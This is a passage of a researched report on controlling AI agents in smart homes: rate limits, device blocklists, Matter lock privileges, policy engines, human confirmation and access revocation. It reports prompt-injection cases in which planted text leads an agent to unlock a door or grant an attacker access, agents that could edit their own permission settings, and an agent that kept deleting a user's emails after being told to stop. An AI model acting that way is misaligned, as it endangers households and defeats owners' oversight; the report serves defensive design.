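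Commands also differ in how much harm they can do, which a plain count doesn't reflect. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* mentions a common variation in which a packet uses one token per byte, so larger packets use more of the allowance. A platform could deduct one token for dimming a lamp and ten for raising the heating by a degree, and b + rT would then limit weighted harm directly. Du and colleagues similarly argue for adding up a measured risk for each action and comparing the sum with a threshold. Their monitor still counts calls, so it avoids the difficulty of deciding how many dimmed lamps equal one degree of extra heating in a baby's bedroom.

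If ordinary use requires a higher limit than the owner can tolerate, no rate limit will work and the owner needs a different control. For example, a family might unlock its front door ten times a day, but unlocking it even once for a stranger would be unacceptable.

### Whose commands count together

A limit also needs a scope, the set of commands that share one bucket. If every device has its own bucket, Jiang restates the standard result that the limit on their combined traffic has the sum of the capacities and the sum of the rates. Ten lamps, each with the bucket of ten, could therefore together receive 1,600 commands in half an hour. According to the textbook chapter, such a group uses its full combined capacity only when all the bursts coincide. Bursts rarely coincide by accident, but an attacker can time them to do so.

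If each agent has its own limit, two agents in one house get two allowances, even if both are changing the same thermostat. A limit for each account covers both agents but also counts the owner's own commands if they go through that account.

Google limits Nest commands at several scopes. A personal-use project accepts 10 device commands a minute from each user, and 5 a minute of any one kind for each device. Each thermostat also has a limit of 5 commands a minute or 100 an hour across all projects and kinds of command, so a household can't get around it by setting up a second project, and an agent can't do so by alternating between mode and temperature changes. In a home with ten Nest devices, the user limit is tighter, so one user's agent can send 10 commands a minute through a single project, not the 50 that the per-device limit would suggest.

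The count also depends on where the platform applies the limit. When one Home Assistant command heats a whole floor, a limiter on the agent's requests counts one command, while a limiter next to the devices counts one for every radiator. Counting at the devices is more accurate, but a cap for the whole home is still necessary for effects that add up, such as several heaters on one circuit. Only the platform can count commands across many homes. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes coordinating budgets across agents, tools and tasks as an open problem, and warns that strict limits can undermine useful work.

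### When the limit blocks the correction

When apps share a rate limit, one app can use up the commands available to another. In an example from Google's Nest documentation, if one app sends a thermostat four commands within a minute, a second app can send only one before Google holds back both until the minute ends. A minute's wait is harmless, but the hourly limit could block an owner for much longer. An agent sending five commands a minute can use up the hourly limit of 100 in about 20 minutes, and its last command can set the thermostat to 32 °C. If the hourly count also resets only when the period ends, an owner who tries to correct the setting through another app may have to wait about 40 minutes. The dial on the thermostat should still work, since the documentation describes the limit as applying to commands from projects, but that only helps someone who is at home.

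Retry rules can make the wait longer. Google advises apps that hit the quota for its Home APIs to use exponential backoff, which means waiting longer after each failed attempt. An app that starts with a one-minute wait and doubles it each time retries after 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 minutes. If the platform starts accepting commands again after 33 minutes, the correction arrives half an hour later than it could have.

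The usual remedy is to exempt commands that move a device towards its safe state. An agent might need a token to turn a heater on, but anybody could turn it off at any time. The textbook chapter describes a similar arrangement for internet telephony, where a token bucket limits downloads but phone calls bypass it.

Seam's limits already leave room for protective actions, whatever the company's reasons. It counts lock and unlock requests separately, so an agent that uses up its 15 unlock requests for the minute doesn't stop anyone from locking the door. It also allows software to delete 20 access codes a minute but create only 10, so an owner can delete codes faster than an agent can add them.

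Exempting the safe direction from the rate limit adds little wear to the device. A heater that is already off can't be switched off again, so each real change to "off" needs a change to "on" first, and those still use tokens. But an agent can use the exemption to hold the device in its safe state, by turning the heating off every time the owner turns it on. The limiter never refuses these commands, so there may be no alert.

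The safe state also depends on circumstances that a fixed rule doesn't capture. "Off" is the wrong state for central heating in a hard frost, and locking the front door protects an empty house but can shut out a child who comes home from school without a key. A platform could check the outdoor temperature or whether anyone is at home, but the exemption from the rate limit would then depend on sensors, and a faulty one could let unlimited commands through at the wrong moment.

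Reserving part of the allowance for people avoids the need to define a safe state. Of a thermostat's 100 commands an hour, the platform might accept 80 from agents and reserve 20 for the owner's app and the household's other controls. The total stays at 100 because a command drains the battery equally whoever sends it. This works only if the platform can tell the agent from its owner, and an agent that can operate the owner's phone or browser could use both allowances.

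## Which actions should be blocked outright, and by what rule?

Where a single command can do unacceptable harm, a platform has to block the command itself. The different rules it could use give similar protection when the owner first sets them up, but very different protection once the devices or their commands change. Suppose a house has some lamps, a thermostat, a front-door lock and a motorised garage door. A year later, the owner buys a smart oven, and a software update gives the lock a new command.

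### Four ways to write the rule

If the platform blocks only "unlock the front door" and "open the garage", the agent can switch on a newly added oven or use any new command the lock gains. Locks gained such a command in Matter, a standard that lets smart-home devices from different makers work together. *Add unbolt support to door lock cluster*, a change to the Matter SDK, the code that makers can build devices on, gave locks an "unbolt" command beside "unlock". Unbolting draws back the bolt without pulling the latch, so anybody can then walk in if the door has an ordinary outside handle. A blocklist that names only "unlock" won't stop this if the platform passes the new command on.

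If an allowlist covers only the lamps and thermostat, the platform refuses both the oven and the unbolt command until the owner adds them. The owner adds each missing permission when something doesn't work, and *Childproofing the Control Plane* calls the long-run result "privilege creep". The owner allows lights, then thermostats, then the garage on arrival, and the agent's authority gradually approaches an administrator's. Device groups speed this up. The essay's allowlist covers every device in a group called "comfort_devices", so the agent can control any new heater the owner adds to that group without a change to the rule.

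A range rule might accept thermostat targets only from 16 to 24 °C. If the agent confuses Fahrenheit with Celsius and sends 68, the platform should refuse the request rather than round it to the nearest permitted value, which would set 24 °C for somebody who wanted 20. The rule doesn't cover a new command that carries no temperature, such as a "boost" button. If someone adds a second thermostat in a nursery, either the rule won't apply to it or the upper limit will be too warm for a baby.

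A context rule depends on circumstances. For example, it might forbid the agent to open the garage when nobody is home. This blocks one of the most useful requests, since a family driving back to an empty house wants the door open. The rule must also apply only to opening, because a ban on every garage command would stop the agent from closing a door that someone left open. A new garden gate wouldn't be covered at all. Widening the rule to a whole device category would cover the gate but block too much. Matter now has a single category for window shades, awnings, gates and garage doors, according to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.5 Introduces Cameras, Closures, and Enhanced Energy Management Capabilities*, so blocking that category would stop the agent from lowering the blinds in an empty house on a hot day.

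Range and context rules only narrow a permission. An agent's access to the oven still depends on whether the platform allows or refuses actions by default, and refusing is the better default for a household that keeps buying devices. A short blocklist is also worth having, because it applies even when the allowlist has grown too broad.

### What makes an action sensitive

Google requires device makers to add a second check before a door unlocks, and before any other operation that may put a device in a "non-secure or disabled state", such as turning off a camera or disabling a security system. This rule misses a heater left on under a curtain, because the heater doesn't lower any protection. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) labels agents' tools by effect and risk, and reserves its "high" label for operations that may cause irreversible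 harm or financial loss, or endanger the user. That covers the heater, but the part about danger mentions only the user, not other people such as a neighbour in the flat below.

Some of Google's outright bans come closer to protecting other people. Its policies for cloud connections prohibit moving passenger vehicles. They also prohibit controlling a pool cover from inside the home, presumably because a person indoors may not see who is in the water.

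Together, these give four questions to ask about a command: is its effect hard to undo, does it lower protection, could it endanger life, and does it affect people who didn't agree to it? The answers often differ between a command and its opposite.

| Command | Hard to undo | Lowers protection | Danger to life | Affects others | Reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock front door | Yes, once someone has entered | Yes | Possible | Everyone inside | Block |
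| Lock front door | Usually not | No | Rare, but real | Anyone outside without a key | Allow |
| Turn oven on | Yes, if it starts a fire | No | Yes | Others in the building | Block |
| Turn oven off | Only the dinner | No | No | Hardly | Allow |
| Switch smart plug on or off | Depends on the load | Depends on the load | Depends on the load | Depends on the load | Decide for each plug |
| Open water valve | Yes, the water damage | No | Rare | The flat below | Block |
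| Close water valve | No | Yes, if it feeds sprinklers | Yes, if it feeds sprinklers | Others on the same supply | Allow, except for sprinklers |
| Silence smoke alarm | No | Yes | Yes | Everyone inside | Block |

An action should be blocked outright if doing it once can cause serious harm that the opposite command won't repair, and if the household has another way to do it. Silencing a smoke alarm meets both conditions. Turning the alarm back on can't undo harm done while it was silent. A person can press the button on the alarm instead, and will then be in the room to see whether the cause is burnt toast.

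Whether to block agents from turning on an oven is harder to decide, because preheating it on the way home is a large part of why people buy a connected one. Google asks makers of devices that pose a heightened safety risk for a safety certificate, and gives hot cooking appliances as an example. But the certificate covers how the maker built the oven, so it doesn't address hazards such as a plastic tray left inside.

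Whether a valve is safe to open or close depends on what the pipe carries. Closing the water main stops a leak, but closing a gas valve can put out a pilot light. If someone then reopens the valve, an old appliance without a flame sensor can leak gas into the room. The platform should therefore block the agent from reopening a gas valve, even where it allows the agent to close it in an emergency.

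Some protection can be lost without any command for a platform to block. According to the Matter Handbook, smoke and carbon monoxide alarms can report under Matter 1.6 that someone has taken them off their mounting. An agent with read-only access could then tell the owner.

### Why a rule by device type fails for smart plugs

Switching a lamp on or off through a plug matters little. But switching on a fan heater the same way may start a fire, switching off a freezer spoils the food in it, and switching off an oxygen machine could kill someone who depends on it. If the platform applies one rule to all plugs, it either stops the agent from controlling lamps or lets it turn on heaters.

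Google requires makers to declare each device accurately, and may remove an integration that presents a space heater as a dimmable light. This rule covers how a maker describes a smart plug, but not what the owner connects to it. Ji and colleagues' labels have the same weakness, because each applies to a whole tool. One tool in their tests schedules actions on any Google Home device, and it is labelled "high" whether the device is an oven or a bedside lamp.

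The owner can write a rule for each plug instead, so that the agent can switch the hall lamp on and off but can't switch the freezer at all. This works until somebody moves a plug, or connects a heater where the Christmas lights used to be. A plug with a power meter could catch that mistake by cutting the power above 200 watts, since a lamp draws perhaps 10 watts and a heater 2,000. But it can only measure the load after switching it on, and a meter can't show that switching off a low-powered medical device would be dangerous. It's simpler to keep freezers, heaters and medical equipment on ordinary sockets, which the agent can't control.

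### When locking is the harmful act

Google's test covers unlocking a door but not locking it. This is sensible most of the time, because a single unlock command can let a stranger in, while locking usually means somebody has to find a key.

Locking a door can be unsafe. It can strand a person who has gone out to the bins in slippers on a freezing night, and someone can use it to keep their partner out. In a fire, unlocking is the safe action, because some doors need a key on the inside as well, and an agent that locks one may trap the people it is trying to protect.

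Matter locks also have a privacy mode that stops anyone from operating the lock from outside, according to Matter.js, an open-source implementation whose definitions come from version 1.5.1 of the specification. It would keep out an ambulance crew, or a carer with a valid code. Nordic Semiconductor's *Matter Interaction Model and interaction types*, a chip maker's guide, shows a controller turning this mode on by changing a setting, without sending a lock command. A rule that covers only "lock" and "unlock" would miss this, so an owner who lets the agent lock the door should block privacy mode separately.

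### What Matter adds at the lock

A limit in the lock itself still applies if the agent finds a way around the platform. Under Matter, each device keeps a list of the controllers, such as hubs and phone apps, that may use it. According to the Matter SDK's *Access Control Guide*, each entry in the list contains a privilege, an authentication method, the controllers it applies to and the parts of the device it covers.

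Matter has four main privilege levels, each including the ones below it. As Matter.js defines them, View lets a controller read the device, Operate lets it perform the device's main function, Manage lets it change lasting settings, and Administer lets it control the access list. A command needs Operate by default, though Matter can require a higher level for particular commands.

Locking and unlocking are both part of a lock's main function, so Operate can't allow one without the other. Operate does separate opening the door from managing other people's codes. In the SDK's example lock, a controller needs Administer to clear a stored credential but not to unbolt the door. This division is useful because a code keeps working after the owner disconnects the agent.

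The list identifies controllers, however, and an agent usually sends its commands through the hub. The lock therefore applies the hub's privilege, which is normally Administer because the hub set up the lock. To limit the agent at the lock, an owner would have to give the agent a separate controller with its own entry, perhaps with View on the lock and Operate on the lamps. The agent could then check whether the door was locked but not move the bolt.

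Matter also makes unlocking a timed command. According to Nordic Semiconductor, this takes two more messages than an ordinary command. The controller first tells the lock how long to wait for the command, and the lock acknowledges this. If the command arrives late, the lock refuses it. An attacker who intercepts an unlock command therefore can't hold it back and release it after the family has left. This doesn't restrain an agent, because the hub completes the extra step for every unlock it sends.

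The "unlock with timeout" command makes the lock relock after a set number of seconds, according to Matter.js. A thirty-second timeout keeps the door from staying unlocked all night, but it still gives a burglar waiting outside plenty of time to get in.

On a Matter lock, the PIN is the protection that could stop an agent. If the RequirePINforRemoteOperation setting is on, the lock requires a PIN with every remote command to lock, unlock, unlock with timeout or toggle, so the same rule covers locking and unlocking. The setting exists only on locks that support PINs and accept them over the network. It is off by default in the SDK's example lock, but manufacturers can choose a different default, so owners have to check their own lock.

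The lock also limits guessing. After a set number of wrong codes (1 to 255), it refuses further codes for 1 to 255 seconds. The SDK's example allows three wrong codes and then shuts down for ten seconds. With those settings, an agent trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would trigger about 3,333 lockouts and need a little over nine hours. With a 255-second lockout, the same search would take almost ten days. Searching all six-digit codes would take a hundred times as long in either case.

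A required code doesn't protect against an agent that already has it. An owner who types the code into the chat once gives it to the agent for the rest of the conversation, and a hub that stores the code and adds it automatically removes the protection from every command.

### How a policy engine decides

A policy engine is a separate program that receives a proposed action and compares it with written rules. Before each command runs, the platform or gateway sends the engine four things: who is asking, which action, on which device, and the circumstances. Cedar calls these the principal, action, resource and context. Two of the rules for the example house could look like this:

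```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"house_agent",
  action == Action::"climate.set_temperature",
  resource in Group::"thermostats"
)
when { context.celsius >= 16 && context.celsius <= 24 };

forbid (
  principal == Agent::"house_agent",
  action == Action::"cover.open_cover",
  resource == Device::"garage_door"
)
unless { context.someone_home };
```

In Cedar, a matching "forbid" overrides any "permit". Cedar allows a request for 21 °C, which meets the permit's condition, and refuses one for 26 °C, which does not. The agent can't open the garage door even when somebody is home, because the second rule only forbids and no rule permits opening the door. If the owner adds a permit for the garage, the agent can open it only when someone is home.

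Where the owner puts the condition matters when a sensor fails. If the owner has added that permit and the presence sensor's battery dies, the platform sends no value for "someone_home". Cedar skips any rule it can't evaluate, so it skips the forbid, the permit still matches, and the door opens even if nobody is home. If the owner writes the condition into the permit instead, Cedar skips the permit and the door stays shut.

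*Childproofing the Control Plane* makes a similar mistake. Its rule against opening the garage compares the device with the group "garage_devices" using "==", which matches only the group itself, whereas "in" would also match the doors in the group. The rule also names an action, "garage.open_door", that isn't in the essay's own list of Home Assistant commands. Cedar would still refuse to open the doors, because nothing else in the essay permits it. But Home Assistant counts garage doors as covers, along with blinds, so if an owner later let the agent open all covers, it could open the garage despite the ban. A blocklist mistake like this shows up only when the forbidden action succeeds, whereas an allowlist mistake usually causes a refusal that somebody complains about.

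The essay also forbids the agent from disabling automations, changing a lock's default or reconfiguring the system. These actions belong on any blocklist because changes to the house's settings can persist after the agent's access ends, and changes to the rules can remove every other limit.

### Judging a request by where it came from

A ban on unlocking blocks the owner as well as an attacker. SEAgent, a system by Ji and colleagues, bases the decision on what influenced the request. They call it mandatory access control, meaning that a central authority sets rules that the programs subject to them can't change.

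In SEAgent, each tool carries five labels. Three describe the operation: whether it acts on local files, outside services or physical devices; whether it reads, writes or executes; and whether its sensitivity is low, moderate or high. The other two record whether the output may contain personal data and whether it may contain content that nobody has checked for malicious instructions. Unlocking a smart lock, for example, is a high-sensitivity execute action on a physical device. While the agent works, SEAgent records which tools and agents passed information to which others, and compares that chain with its rules. One rule blocks any write or execute action of moderate or high sensitivity that follows unchecked content from an outside service. SEAgent allows any action whose chain matches no rule.

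SEAgent was demonstrated on a group of cooperating agents, one of which controlled a door lock. Another, a web-search agent, had hidden instructions to have the door unlocked before every search. Without SEAgent, when the user searched for something, the search agent broadcast the unlock request and the lock agent obeyed. SEAgent refused the same unlock because the request originated with an unverified agent. An owner who asked the lock agent directly would still be able to unlock the door.

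In simulated attacks on agents with 80 tools, attempts to cause physical harm succeeded against an unprotected agent 21.76% of the time when the attacker's text arrived in a tool's output and 80% of the time when it arrived through a database the agent consulted. None succeeded against SEAgent. On AgentDojo, another set of simulated attacks, SEAgent reduced the success rate from 39.14% to zero.

Those zeros depend on correct labels. A language model proposed the labels and people corrected them. The model and the people agreed perfectly on what each tool acts on, but less well on sensitivity, where their agreement was 0.77 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). For example, the people rated sending an indoor robot to another room as moderately sensitive, while the model rated it as highly sensitive. A new device with a wrong or missing label could pass unnoticed. Ji and colleagues also assume that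 agents overstep only when an outsider's text prompts them, so the results don't cover an agent that heats the wrong room by mistake.

### What the refusals cost

In one version of a test of everyday requests, SEAgent wrongly refused two harmless tasks, both of which needed three or more tools. Those two were 5.13% of the tasks that needed that many tools. At that rate, a household that made ten such requests a day would get a wrong refusal about every other day.

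In both cases the agent had consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Similar requests are common at home. Someone might ask the agent to look up the temperature for baking a loaf and set the oven, or to check the forecast and turn the heating down if the afternoon will be warm. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would fix both refusals. But anybody can edit Wikipedia, so the label would also reopen the route the rule was meant to close.

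In a version of the test that used SEAgent's memory component, the share of correct tool calls also fell, from 72.97% to 68.29%, and the time for a one-tool task rose from 1.83 to 5.79 seconds, which is a long time to wait for a light to turn on. Almost none of the added time comes from checking the rules, which took a few thousandths of a second in a separate test, so a household that wanted only a policy engine wouldn't notice a delay.

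Letting in a carer is harder. Suppose an agency messages that a replacement is coming, and the owner asks the agent to give that person access. Ji and colleagues tested an attack on a nearly identical request in a simulated home protected by another defence, CaMeL. The owner asked the agent to grant access to their daughter, whose ID was in a recent message. An attacker had added text to the message that replaced her ID with a different one, and the agent gave the attacker access. The owner had asked for every step, so an allowlist that included granting access would have let the attack through. A rule against granting access after reading an unchecked message would stop the attacker, but it would also keep the agent from giving access to the daughter or the carer.

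For regular visits, the lock can control entry without the agent. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.2 Application Cluster Specification* (2023) lets a lock store users whose codes work only between a start and an end time. It also allows disposable users and expiring users, whose codes stop working a set number of minutes after first use. The owner gives the carer a code for the weeks of the contract, and the lock enforces the dates even if the agent is offline or hostile. This doesn't cover a carer who arrives on an unplanned day or a replacement whom nobody has set up.

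When an unlock is refused, most people can walk to the door or use another app, but for someone who can't get out of bed, the refusal may remove the reason for having a smart lock. If they have fallen, it puts their life at risk. A narrower permission might suit them better, such as letting the agent unlock the door between eight and nine on weekdays, with a thirty-second timeout. A planted instruction could then unlock the door during only 5 of the week's 168 hours, when somebody is expecting a visitor. An attacker who learns the schedule can aim for those hours, so the owner might also want a person to approve each unlock. Google's ban doesn't allow this exception. On Home Assistant, the household would have to add the policy engine itself, and somebody would have to update its rules when the carer's hours change.

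## Does asking a person to confirm make a sensitive action safe?

Instead of blocking or allowing an action outright, a platform can hold the command until a person agrees. Someone who can't get out of bed could then let a carer in, and a family could preheat the oven from the train. Confirmation protects them only if a person answers, rather than the agent, and only if that person has read the question.

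### Four ways to ask

Google's *Secondary User Verification*, a guide for device makers, describes two checks. In the milder one, the device maker's server first refuses the command with an error. Google Assistant then asks the user "Are you sure?" and, after a yes, resends the command with an extra field recording the answer, so the maker learns only that somebody agreed. *Why does a smart lock need a PIN in Google Home?*, from the lock maker Tedee, describes a hypothetical stranger who phones an empty house, where an answering machine plays the caller's voice next to a smart speaker. Such a caller could say "yes" as easily as "unlock the door", and so could an agent able to play speech in the room. Google advises against using the spoken yes for security devices.

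The stronger check is a PIN, which device makers must require before Assistant unlocks a lock, opens a door, garage, gate or window, switches off a camera or disarms an alarm. A PIN shows that someone knows the code but doesn't identify them. In an example from the lock maker Nuki, the owner says the four digits aloud, so a guest in the hall could overhear them. Assistant then sends the command to the maker again, with the code as an ordinary field. An agent that has the code and can send the command could fill in that field itself.

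A prompt on a locked phone checks that the person answering can unlock the phone with a fingerprint, face or passcode, which may include a partner or teenager who knows the passcode. An agent running elsewhere can't answer the prompt, but one that operates the phone's screen might tap "approve". Requiring a fingerprint for each approval would prevent that.

Approval inside the agent's own app, such as Claude's request before it calls a Home Assistant tool, shows only that someone is at the screen. The app draws the buttons, so the model can't press them by writing text. But a coding agent that can edit its own settings might add a rule that approves the action in advance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists changes to the agent's permission settings among the actions an automated checker should block. The platform also can't detect whether anybody approved a command, because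 the command looks the same either way.

| Form | Who is verified | Could the agent supply the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken yes | Nobody | Yes, if it can play speech near the microphone |
| PIN | Anyone who knows the code | Yes, if it has the code and can submit it |
| Prompt on a locked phone | Anyone who can unlock the phone | Only if it can operate the phone |
| Approval in the agent's app | Whoever is at the screen | Possibly, by changing its own settings |

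The app needs a default for when nobody is there to answer. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, unattended runs of its coding agent, Claude Code, refuse tool calls that need approval unless a rule or script has already approved them. Under the same default, an agent that checks a house at night could operate the lock only if the owner had given permission in advance.

Writing "ask me first" in the agent's instructions doesn't create any of these checks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

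### Google's rule and its opt-out

Google introduced its general rule for smart-home devices on 11 March 2021, as part of a wider quality and safety update. Integrations that could unlock a door or leave a device "in an unprotected state" had to include "secondary user verification", according to 9to5Google's *Google adding quality, performance guidelines for smart home devices*. New integrations had until 12 April to comply. Google would check existing ones at their next annual recertification, so the rule didn't apply to every lock at once.

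Some products already had such a check. In *Google assistant, HA Covers, voice and security*, a Home Assistant forum thread about a version that predates the policy, one user explains how to require a spoken PIN for a garage door. Each door was supposed to have a switch labelled "Disable Two Factor Authentication", but another user couldn't find it and could still open the door without the PIN.

The 2021 policy also let developers offer users the choice to turn off the second check once they had set it up, and Google supplied a template for the warning. Perrigo (2021), in *Google sets some guidelines for Assistant-enabled smart devices*, interpreted this as moving responsibility from Google and the developer to the user who agreed. But only one person gets the warning, and a break-in would affect everyone in the house.

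Google's current policy still allows the opt-out, but only for integrations that connect through a maker's cloud service, and it requires "precise and clear" wording. The policy accepts either a password or PIN or "confirmation on a secured mobile device". These options offer very different protection if an agent might know the PIN. Google also prohibits apps built on its Home APIs from bypassing the platform's safety checks, even by accident.

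Owners can leave some devices without confirmation even if they never opt out of it. In Homey's *Enable PIN Protected Devices for Google Assistant*, a guide to a smart-home hub, the owner switches on a four-digit PIN and then selects the devices it protects. An owner who adds a lock later should check whether it's selected.

### How often people approve without reading

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported 93%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless.

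Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous command when asked to confirm it. In the study, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in a test environment, knowing they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one confirmation prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

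The testers weren't protecting their own projects, and a person might check a prompt about their own front door more carefully. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing most prompts with an automated checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. A version of the checker missed 17% of 52 real cases of the company's agent overstepping in an earlier test. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

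Yan's experiment is closer to household use. Its results cover 113 people from outside the software industry who each supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 96 of the 238 unrequested ones, or 40%. On average, they spent a total of 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

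Some of those approvals may have been deliberate. Thirty of the 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the approval rate falls to 32%. That is still high for actions such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet, which 12 of the 34 approved.

Another group of 35 people first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and approved 67% of the unrequested actions the agent asked about. Yan can't say how much of the difference from the first group came from the rules, because people saw only the prompts their own rules produced. Both groups reported a similarly strong sense of control, so an owner who sets every device to "ask" may feel safer than they are.

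People also report that they don't always read permission requests carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent to work faster.

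Many users turn confirmation prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips the prompts, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files, 80 of which involved automatic approval. The reports cover only cases of damage, so they can't show how often automatic approval goes well. In a home, one click on "don't ask again" for the garage door would let the agent operate it without asking from then on.

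Repeated requests weaken confirmation further. If someone had a 40% chance of approving a harmful request each time, independently, an agent that asked three times would get approval 78% of the time. A person who has just refused might be more suspicious the next time, or might press "yes" to stop the prompts. In its guide for device makers, Google recommends ending the attempt after too many wrong PINs and sending the user to the device's own app. A platform could treat refused prompts the same way.

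### What infusion pumps show

Hospitals have a longer record of asking people to confirm a physical action. A smart infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein and compares the programmed dose with a library of limits for each drug. When a dose exceeds a soft limit, the pump gives a warning that staff can override. A hard limit stops the infusion until staff reprogram the pump. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* points out that staff can also get past a hard limit by no longer using the dose-checking software.

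Kuitunen, Niittynen and colleagues (2020), in *Systemic Defenses to Prevent Intravenous Medication Errors in Hospitals*, reviewed 46 studies, 11 of them on smart pumps. They found that staff often overrode soft limits, and concluded that hard limits, which staff can't override, accounted for most of the intercepted errors. In the uncontrolled studies, 4.8% to 14% of soft alerts led staff to avert an error. They didn't calculate a combined override rate because the studies used different measures and designs, and most of the evidence was low quality.

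*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* covers more than 370,000 infusion starts in one newborn intensive care unit from 2014 to 2016. Staff overrode 79% of the alerts for exceeding a soft maximum. Soft alerts were still useful, since staff reprogrammed or cancelled 2,093 infusions after seeing one. The hard limits stopped 160 attempts, some at 7 to 29 times the maximum dose.

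Overriding an alert can be the right decision, as when a doctor wants an unusually high dose for a very sick baby. But AHRQ PSNet's *High-alert medication administration and intravenous smart pumps* (2019), a US health agency's summary, reports a more worrying finding from several hospitals, where staff overrode most alerts whether or not the drug was among those most likely to cause serious harm. By contrast, 76.6% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. People may intend to take more care with dangerous requests but not do so when they are busy.

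Hard limits miss errors too, because a wrong dose can fall within the permitted range. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* describes a hospital survey that found 37 infusions running at the wrong rate and 14 with the wrong drug. The researchers estimated that a stand-alone smart pump would have prevented only one of these errors. Similarly, a thermostat's permitted range doesn't stop an agent from heating the wrong room.

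The comparison supports hard limits on extreme values at home and suggests that people will dismiss frequent warnings. But the override rates don't transfer to homes. A nurse has training, is usually beside the patient, and is answering a question about a dose they have just programmed. A homeowner may be at work, answering a question about something the agent chose. They could be more suspicious than the nurse, or unable to tell whether the request makes sense. The pumps also guard mainly against honest mistakes, while an agent following planted instructions may choose a request that looks routine.

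Hospital staff can also get around a hard limit by working outside the drug library, where the limits don't apply. In the studies that Kuitunen and colleagues reviewed, compliance with the library ranged from 62% to 98%. Similarly, a lock's owner who finds Google's ban annoying can connect the lock through a volunteer's server.

### The case for better prompts

Supporters of confirmation can reply that most of these results come from poorly designed prompts. A coding agent may ask for approval dozens of times a session, inside its own app, for commands that even a programmer may struggle to interpret. A household platform could instead ask twice a day, on a phone, whether to unlock the front door.

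The evidence partly supports asking less often. Anthropic's testers caught more than three times as many dangerous commands early in a session as after 50 prompts, though even at the start they missed about five in six. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. That suggests people think harder about a whole plan than about a single request, although some may have just wanted a different plan. For a household, this would mean letting an agent control the lights without a prompt and requiring confirmation for the oven and the garage.

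Confirming on a separate device helps because the agent no longer writes the question. An agent that writes the prompt can describe an unlock as "routine check of the front door". Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before its automated checker reads a request, so that the agent can't persuade the checker to approve it. A platform could protect a person in the same way by generating the prompt from the command itself.

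The prompt should also describe what will happen in the house. In 31 of the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users had seen the command but not its effect on their files. Google's guide gives a better example, in which a user asks Assistant to switch an air conditioner to heat without giving a temperature, and Assistant asks whether to set the heat to 28 degrees. The user may not have known that the last setting was 28. Salerno and colleagues also recommend showing whether the person can reverse the action.

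But clear wording isn't enough by itself. Yan's participants all saw plain descriptions, including the amount of money or the recipient, and still approved 40% to 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, depending on the group. Even an accurate description may not help a person spot an attack. In the simulated home that Ji and colleagues tested, an attacker replaced the daughter's ID with their own, and the owner would not have noticed the change from a prompt showing only the ID. The owner would have needed to see a name, and the platform would have had to get that name from a source other than the attacker's message.

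None of these studies tested rare, clearly worded prompts on a separate device in real homes, so the combination may work better than the figures suggest. Until somebody tests it, confirmation is reasonable where a household could live with an occasional wrong approval, such as preheating an empty oven. Blocking is still the better rule for most front doors. An owner who depends on remote unlocking can limit it to certain hours, as in the carer's case, and require a fingerprint for each unlock.

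The platform should let an approval expire, so that approving a request at six doesn't unlock the door for a courier who left at four. It should treat silence as a refusal when the agent wants to unlock a door, but not when it wants to shut off the water to a burst pipe, because the water would keep running while the agent waited for an answer. For locks, Google's guide already suggests a spoken yes before locking and requires a PIN before unlocking.

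## How quickly and completely can an agent's access be withdrawn?

If a harmful command gets past the rate limit, the blocklist and a hurried human approval, the owner can still disconnect the agent. Disconnecting it stops new commands, though not always immediately, and doesn't undo anything the agent has already done.

### Access tokens and refresh tokens

When an owner connects an agent through OAuth, the platform usually issues two credentials. The access token goes with every request and expires within an hour or so. The refresh token lasts much longer, and the software uses it to get a new access token whenever the old one expires, without asking the owner. An agent can therefore still have access months after the owner connected it.

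*OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026), a draft internet standard, distinguishes both credentials from the authorization, which is the owner's permission for the agent to act. An owner who clicks "remove" withdraws that permission, and the platform then has to disable every credential based on it.

| Credential | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Home Assistant access token | 30 minutes |
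| Home Assistant refresh token | Until someone deletes it, or 90 days without use |
| Home Assistant long-lived access token | 10 years |
| Google access token | About an hour |
| Google refresh token, project still in testing | 7 days |
| Google refresh token, published project | No fixed end; six months without use |

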